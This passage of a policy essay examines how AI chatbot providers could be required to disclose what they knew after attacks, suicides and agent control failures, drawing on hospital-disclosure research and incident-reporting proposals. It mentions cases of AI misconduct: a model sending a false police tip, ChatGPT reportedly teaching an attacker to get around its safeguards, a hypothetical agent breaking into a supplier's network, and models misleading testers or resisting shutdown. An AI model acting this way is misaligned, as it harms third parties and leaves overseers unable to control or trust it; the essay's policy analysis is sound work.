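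Even so, the estimate is surprisingly large. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental-health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that killings by such people rose by half, unless the laws also deterred many people from seeking treatment. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in these years, partly because of the crack cocaine trade. Edwards had to measure cocaine use with arrests in some years and drug deaths in others. He also had no data on what patients told their therapists, so the study can't show that patients' silence caused the extra deaths.

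Laws that only allowed a warning had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out harm. A later study, *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018), similarly suggests that making psychiatrists liable for patients' suicides may do harm. It isn't fully independent support, since Edwards worked on both studies.

### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

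A duty to disclose afterwards has a closer parallel in hospitals. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. When the health system found no error, it explained why and defended itself. By 2003 it was also looking for injuries that patients hadn't complained about, for example through staff reports. According to the argument at the start of this section, this approach should have been expensive.

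Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and discharges, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
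| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

The programme may not have caused the improvement, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years and the study had no comparison hospitals. The hospital system also had its own insurer and often accepted legal responsibility itself, which spared individual doctors. A later, better-designed study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims or legal costs than the comparison hospitals, and none had worse ones.

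The benefit to patients is less clear. Michigan paid fewer people each year, either because it made fewer serious mistakes or because fewer injured patients pressed a claim. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues found in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* that 91% of the incidents handled by such programmes didn't qualify for compensation, and that the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* compares this with about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits nationally in 2015. People with more serious injuries are more likely to sue, so the gap doesn't prove that hospitals underpaid. Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reports that researchers haven't shown that the programmes make care safer.

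Laws that only protect apologies have a worse record. Thirty-nine states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference to surgeons. Doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and their average payments rose. A likely reason is that patients usually notice a surgical error anyway, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only when the doctor apologises.

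An earlier study by Ho and Liu suggests the opposite. It found that payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a research review. But the data covered only cases that ended in a payment, so the study could not show whether more patients had sued. Pennsylvania has required hospitals to disclose serious errors since 2002. According to *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses that summarises the research, claims per admission did not change there, but claims involving a disclosed error settled for more. This may be because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries most often.

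The families of people harmed after chatbot conversations are more like the non-surgical patients, because they can't see a provider's flags or staff messages. Disclosure would probably lead to some lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have filed, which would cost providers money but benefit families whose claims are sound.

### What legal protections cost the injured

Lawmakers have several ways to make disclosure less risky, and each takes something from the people who were hurt.

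| Protection | What it keeps out of court | What the injured lose |
|---|---|---|
| Apology law | Expressions of sympathy and sometimes admissions of fault | Possibly the clearest admission they will ever get |
| Later-repairs rule | A later fix, as proof of earlier fault | An easy way to show that the company could have done better |
| Privilege for medical safety reviews | A hospital's own analysis of what went wrong | The findings of the people who knew most about it |
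| Safe harbour | Whatever the law promises not to use against the discloser | Little if they can still prove the facts, or everything if it blocks the claim |

Only five of the 39 American states with apology laws protect admissions of fault, according to Holland & Hart's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability*. British Columbia's law also protects them, and it isn't limited to doctors. If the Tumbler Ridge cases moved there, as OpenAI wants, the families probably couldn't use Altman's letter of apology to prove liability. California's law protects expressions of sympathy but not statements of fault, and federal courts don't always apply state apology laws.

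American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury as proof of fault, so that companies won't leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it will look like a confession. A plaintiff can still mention the repair for other purposes, such as answering a company's claim that no fix was possible. OpenAI has refused to say when it loosened its referral threshold, and the date could matter at trial. The rule would probably keep the change from the jury if OpenAI made it after 10 February, but not if it made it before then. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is an assessment rather than a repair, and many courts don't extend the rule to assessments.

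Since 2005 a federal law has protected American hospitals from having to disclose the safety analyses they prepare for specialist safety organisations. Patients can still get their medical records, but may have to pay experts to repeat an analysis the hospital already has. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of hospital errors, and courts have had to decide which records that right covers and which the federal law protects.

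Safe harbours can also be too generous. American banks have broad protection from customers' lawsuits over suspicious-activity reports, and they are not allowed to tell a customer that they filed one. An innocent customer whose bank then closes the account may never find out why. The same protection would give AI providers even less reason not to refer harmless users. A safe harbour for disclosure after an attack would not have that effect. If it were narrow, like aviation's ban on using an accident board's conclusions in court, victims could still prove the underlying facts.

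### How far the comparisons carry

Research on hospitals shows that an organisation can look for its own mistakes, admit them and pay for them without a rise in claims. The comparison with AI companies fits best when a chatbot's replies cause the harm. If a user dies after the model encouraged suicide, the provider can identify the customer and examine what its product did, much as a hospital reviews a patient's treatment. The comparison is weaker for an attacker whom the company had not referred to the police, because the victims were never customers, the attacker was the direct cause, and one shooting can lead to dozens of lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system also offered patients compensation, which a duty to disclose would not require.

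Companies file huge numbers of reports if regulators punish them only for failing to report, as banks have done. AI providers would probably respond the same way, though nobody has shown that they already do. Over-reporting by AI providers would do more harm than it does in banking, because a mistaken referral to the police can send armed officers to someone's door.

Therapists' experience makes it plausible that some people would stop confiding in chatbots, but one disputed estimate isn't enough to establish how many would stop or how much harm their silence would do. A patient who hides violent thoughts from a therapist loses treatment that might have helped, but a chatbot user loses something only if the chatbot would have responded well. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker.

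No study has measured whether disclosure makes AI providers scan fewer conversations. Google's deleted chats and the allegations about Meta's research rules suggest a narrower risk that staff will study less and write less down. A duty to monitor users would do little to prevent that. Requiring reviewers to record their reasons would address it more directly, though they could still word those reasons with a future lawsuit in mind.

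## What should a disclosure rule require?

Written reasons help outsiders only if a rule makes the company produce them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a duty to report serious AI incidents into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers the duty, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. Most of the working provisions it covers name a recipient but leave the trigger or the deadline undefined. A rule on retrospective disclosure would have to define all four elements, as well as which records the company must preserve unaltered, what its account must contain, and who checks that account.

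### Which events should count

A legislature could copy the EU and require disclosure when a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm. That would limit the number of reports, but it would leave the provider to judge its own chatbot's role. Alternatively, the legislature could require disclosure only if the provider had flagged the user. That would spare companies from writing empty reports, but a company that scanned less would have less to disclose.

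For violent attacks, a better rule would require disclosure once someone had died or been seriously injured and the provider learned that the attacker had used its service, whether or not the service contributed to the attack or the provider knew of the danger beforehand. The provider could answer that it had no earlier warning signs, but it would have to say so explicitly and would face a penalty if the answer was false.

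Suicides need a different trigger because providers often don't hear about them and because there are so many. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 727,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If one in ten of those people used ChatGPT, a rule that covered every user's suicide would produce about 1,400 cases a week for OpenAI alone. The duty to disclose could begin when a coroner or a close relative asks.

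A disclosure rule should cover control failures by AI agents even when nobody is hurt, so that others can learn about a fault before it harms anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three American standards and security agencies, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. PYMNTS reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. The bill could cover models that try to get around controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being switched off, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

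Companies will also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The time limit for disclosure should therefore also start when a victim, user or outside researcher notifies the company.

### How fast to freeze records and report

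A duty to freeze records after an attack can only save what still exists. In the warehouse case, 139 days passed between the man's message and the stabbings. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. On that schedule, anything the man wrote on 3 March that the software had not flagged would have been deleted in early April.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if investigators need them. They would also allow longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. For chatbots, that could mean keeping the full file for a year whenever a provider bans someone for violent content or considers a referral. Most of those people will never hurt anyone, so the provider should make the files inaccessible to ordinary staff and not use them for training.

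Within 24 hours of learning an attacker's name, a provider should reasonably be able to preserve everything else related to the case, including reviewers' notes, staff messages, the referral threshold and a copy of the model version involved. That deadline is reasonable because the provider can stop deletion without first interpreting the records.

Writing the first account takes more judgment, and proposals differ on how long to allow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest. Moran's bill would allow seven days from discovery. Speed matters most when there may be an accomplice or a second target. The case for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong, and a company that has published a mistake may be slow to correct it, as Microsoft was.

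A rule could set different deadlines for different parts of the disclosure. The company would give police names, linked accounts and any sign of continuing danger within 24 hours. It would provide a dated list of signals and decisions within seven days, since most of that comes straight from logs. It would have 60 days to explain the reasons for its decisions, and would do so only after staff had been interviewed separately. It would have to correct any error as soon as it found it.

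A disclosure should give the dates of the first warning sign, the event, its detection and the notification, because the length of a delay depends on which date it is measured from. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The report came fairly quickly after detection, but the police measured from the tip and complained of a delay of about two months.

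### What the account must contain

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about any tools an agent used, such as a web browser. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including classifiers, and a log of changes to the system.

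Their list concentrates on the AI system. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as documented safeguards and the route by which staff escalate a concern. A rule about earlier warnings would need more detail on people and decisions:

| | In the first account | Kept for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Date and type of each flag, ban, complaint or relevant test result | Full conversations, replies included, and classifier scores |
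| Who saw them | Job role, date and time spent | Names, access logs and staff messages |
| Threshold | The wording then in force and the date it took effect | Earlier versions and the discussion behind them |
| Decision | What the company decided, the decider's role, the reasons recorded then, and any contrary recommendation | Drafts, messages and interviews |
| Similar cases | How many users received the same flag that month, and how many of those cases staff read, escalated and referred | A random sample of the files |
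| System | Model version, tools and permissions | Change logs, test records and a working copy of the model |

The entry on contrary recommendations would require OpenAI to answer yes or no on whether its investigators had wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI's denial to Bond left that question open.

The disclosure should also include the chatbot's replies. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist who revealed some of the Tumbler Ridge conversations learned that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, disclosing only the attacker's messages would omit one of the most important facts in the case.

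When an incident involves an agent, investigators need to know which tools were available and what each one did. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies record a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds authentication tokens, which give an agent access to a service, because they help show whose permission it was using. The agent's written reasoning can also help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action.

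Companies would be most likely to resist disclosing the figures on similar cases, because the figures take work to collect and could reveal that a policy failed many times.

### Recipients, checks and penalties

The investigator should get everything. The police should get whatever bears on the crime or a continuing danger, and the public should get the left-hand column of the table, with personal details removed. A bereaved family should get the same account as the public, but earlier and in person. The rule should treat conversations separately. After a suicide, a relative who asks should learn how many messages the provider flagged and whether anyone read them, but a coroner should decide whether to release what the dead person wrote.

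Competitors need product signals as well, or they may repeat the same mistake. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share some information about flaws and threats. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and it is unclear how the companies use it. It may not cover a model's tendency to encourage suicidal users.

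Someone also has to check the company's account. The cheapest option is for a senior executive to certify it, which at least gives one person a reason to question it. An outside auditor would be more independent, although the company would be paying for the audit. A public investigator who can read staff messages and question employees under oath would be the most reliable check, and the most expensive. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for strong standards on conflicts of interest and warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for analysing AI incidents.

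Penalties and checks can partly substitute for each other. Suppose that admitting an overruled warning would cost a company $20 million in damages, and that an omission has a 1 in 5 chance of being discovered. If the company would still owe the damages when caught, leaving the warning out saves it $16 million on average, so the penalty has to exceed $80 million to make disclosure less expensive. If giving an investigator access to staff messages raises the chance of discovery to 1 in 2, a penalty above $20 million is enough. According to InternetUA, the maximum fine in Moran's bill is $2 million, which would be too low in both cases.

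The rule should penalise knowing or reckless omissions. A company that promptly corrects an honest mistake should not be penalised, because a penalty would give it a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected. If a company destroys frozen records, a court could also presume that they were unfavourable to it.

### Three designs and their supporters

Under full publication, the company would release its account and the supporting records to the public, with narrow redactions, so nobody would have to trust a regulator to ask the right questions. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and the British Columbia government have argued for something similar in court, where both wanted most of the chat logs unsealed. Public sharing is also the last of the ten practices in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

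The second design would send the records confidentially to an independent investigator, who would publish findings. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a smaller scheme for Utah, designed by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes, and companies in the state's testing programme would pledge to publish the findings. An investigator can compare many private files without making them public. But because developers would help investigate under the Utah scheme, it would need safeguards against companies steering inquiries into their own products.

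OpenAI has proposed part of this design. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a system for companies to share failures, misuse and near misses with authorities. OpenAI's later plan for a national law, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, adds independent auditing but builds on the California and New York acts. If that law kept the acts' definition of a critical safety incident, it would not cover a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

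Disclosure only through courts is close to current American practice. Weichel reported that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's conversations and sued after the company refused. Victims' lawyers use this route because they have no other option, and some companies prefer it because they don't have to hand over anything until someone has a legal claim. It has merits, because witnesses testify under oath and each side has a strong reason to find what the other left out. It also usually leaves harmless users' files alone.

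### A flagged user who kills

In one version of the warehouse case, a reviewer warned on 5 March that the man might attack someone, and nobody followed up. One of his two victims died, and the man is awaiting trial.

Full publication would reveal the warning within days. It would also put his conversations in front of future jurors, and a court might order the company to stop publishing. The reviewer's colleagues would recognise her from her role and the date. The company would write every sentence knowing that the lawyers about to sue it would read it, so a frank explanation of the delay would be unlikely.

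An investigator could read the staff messages immediately, interview the reviewer and her managers separately, and arrange a blind review before the case became widely known. The design would fail if the investigator could not compel evidence, or if every finding had to wait for the criminal trial. To avoid a long delay, the investigator could publish the dates and staffing facts early and withhold the man's words.

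Victims could obtain the same messages through a lawsuit, but they might never sue if they didn't know the warning existed. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had information that was leaked to a newspaper. A company could also settle before any document became public.

### A suicide that no employee saw coming

Suppose a 24-year-old woman talks to a chatbot most nights for five months. The software flags 60 of her messages for self-harm, no employee opens any of them, and she dies by suicide.

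Full publication does the most damage here. She harmed nobody, and strangers would read her most private thoughts. Detailed accounts of suicide can also lead vulnerable readers to imitate it. People who knew her would recognize her even if her name were removed.

No employee saw the signals in this case, but someone at the company chose to let software handle self-harm flags without a human reader. The account should include when that happened, who approved it and what the company knew about how well the software worked. A form limited to her file would omit these facts.

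An investigator could not examine 1,400 such deaths a week, but could take a random sample and look closely at clusters, such as 30 deaths involving the same model version. That would be a good way to find a faulty product, though most families would get no investigation into their own case. Those families would still need the right to a short factual account from the company.

Her parents may have the conversations on her phone, so a lawsuit could begin without the company's help. They would then have to spend years finding out whether anyone read the flags. Many families would not sue, and a court that hears one case won't see a pattern across hundreds of them.

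### An agent that breaks into another company

In the third case, testers notice in April that an agent has twice tried passwords it found outside its task. They record this as a quirk. In July the same agent breaks into a supplier's network.

Publication works much better here because there may be no user whose privacy needs protecting. Other companies need the information quickly, and Anthropic has already published comparable accounts voluntarily. The supplier should have time to fix the flaw before publication. But if the company left the April tests out of its account, outsiders would have no way of knowing they existed.

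An investigator could demand the test records and rerun the same model. That requires technical staff and preserved copies of the model and the agent's environment, since the agent's behaviour may depend on both. The rerun could also give misleading results. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

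Courts are weakest in this case because the supplier may be the only party with a claim, and it might settle quietly rather than reveal its poor security. Other firms that run the same agent would then learn nothing from either company.

These failures suggest that a rule should combine several methods of disclosure. Investigators are most needed after attacks, while companies can usually publish an account of a control incident as soon as they have fixed the vulnerability. After suicides, families need a right to ask what the company knew, and a regulator needs to see a sample of cases. Lawsuits should remain available for all three kinds of event, because investigators can miss things and don't compensate anyone.

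### Warnings that looked harmless at the time

If a rule covers "relevant" signals, someone has to decide after the event which ones were relevant. A company could leave out a flag because its reviewer had found nothing wrong, and an overeager investigator could include every gloomy remark the attacker had typed.

A mechanical rule avoids much of this by requiring the company to list every flag for violence in the year before an attack, including those its staff dismissed, with the reason they recorded at the time. In the version of the warehouse case where the reviewer took the message for an outburst of anger, the entry would include her judgment and its date. If she recorded no reason, the company would say so rather than add one she thought of later.

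Messages that nobody flagged before the attack should go in a separate list, marked as found afterwards. Suppose that in June the man asked what time the warehouse changed shifts. The police may need to see that question, but the public account should not present it as a warning the company ignored.

Hindsight also affects how people judge test results. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. People who know about the July break-in will judge the risk from the April quirk to be more foreseeable than they otherwise would. The same guidance tells companies to set up severity scoring for incidents and near misses in advance, so the company's account could give the score testers assigned to the quirk in April. If testers logged 400 similar quirks that spring and only one agent later broke into anything,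 the account should include that total too.

If a company lists harmless signals, journalists can present any of them in a headline as proof of negligence. Publishing the similar cases alongside them will help careful readers, but probably not everyone.

### Small providers and downloadable models

OpenAI argues in a policy statement that frontier safety requirements should apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, and not to startups. That makes sense for rules about catastrophic risk but less sense for rules about suicides and attacks, since a small company can run a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers on somebody else's model. Matias and Zhang would judge a system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used to train it.

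A small provider could have a lighter duty. It would preserve whatever records it holds, answer the same basic questions on a standard form, and get more time to explain its reasons. It would not need investigators working overnight, but it should have to publish its deletion schedule in advance.

Some large providers also lack logs for particular customers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may prevent a full investigation, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies. A rule could also require the customer to keep the records. A hospital has good reasons not to let an AI company store patients' messages, but it can store them itself.

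The developer of a downloadable model may never see users' conversations with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover every company involved in putting a model into use. The company hosting the model would report what it knew about its users and what it had flagged. The developer would report product signals, such as pre-release test results and complaints it received. Tool providers could help too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that both the company running an agent and the provider of a tool it uses can log what the agent does. A bank, for example, would have its own record of what an agent did on its website even if the agent's operator kept none.

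American officials have not yet worked out how to divide these duties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among areas for future work.

If someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer, there may be no company with access to the conversations. Police may still recover them from an attacker's computer, but there would be no flags, reviewers or referral decision to disclose. A law could require such models to send conversations to their developers, but that would put millions of private users under surveillance, and anyone planning an attack could remove the feature.
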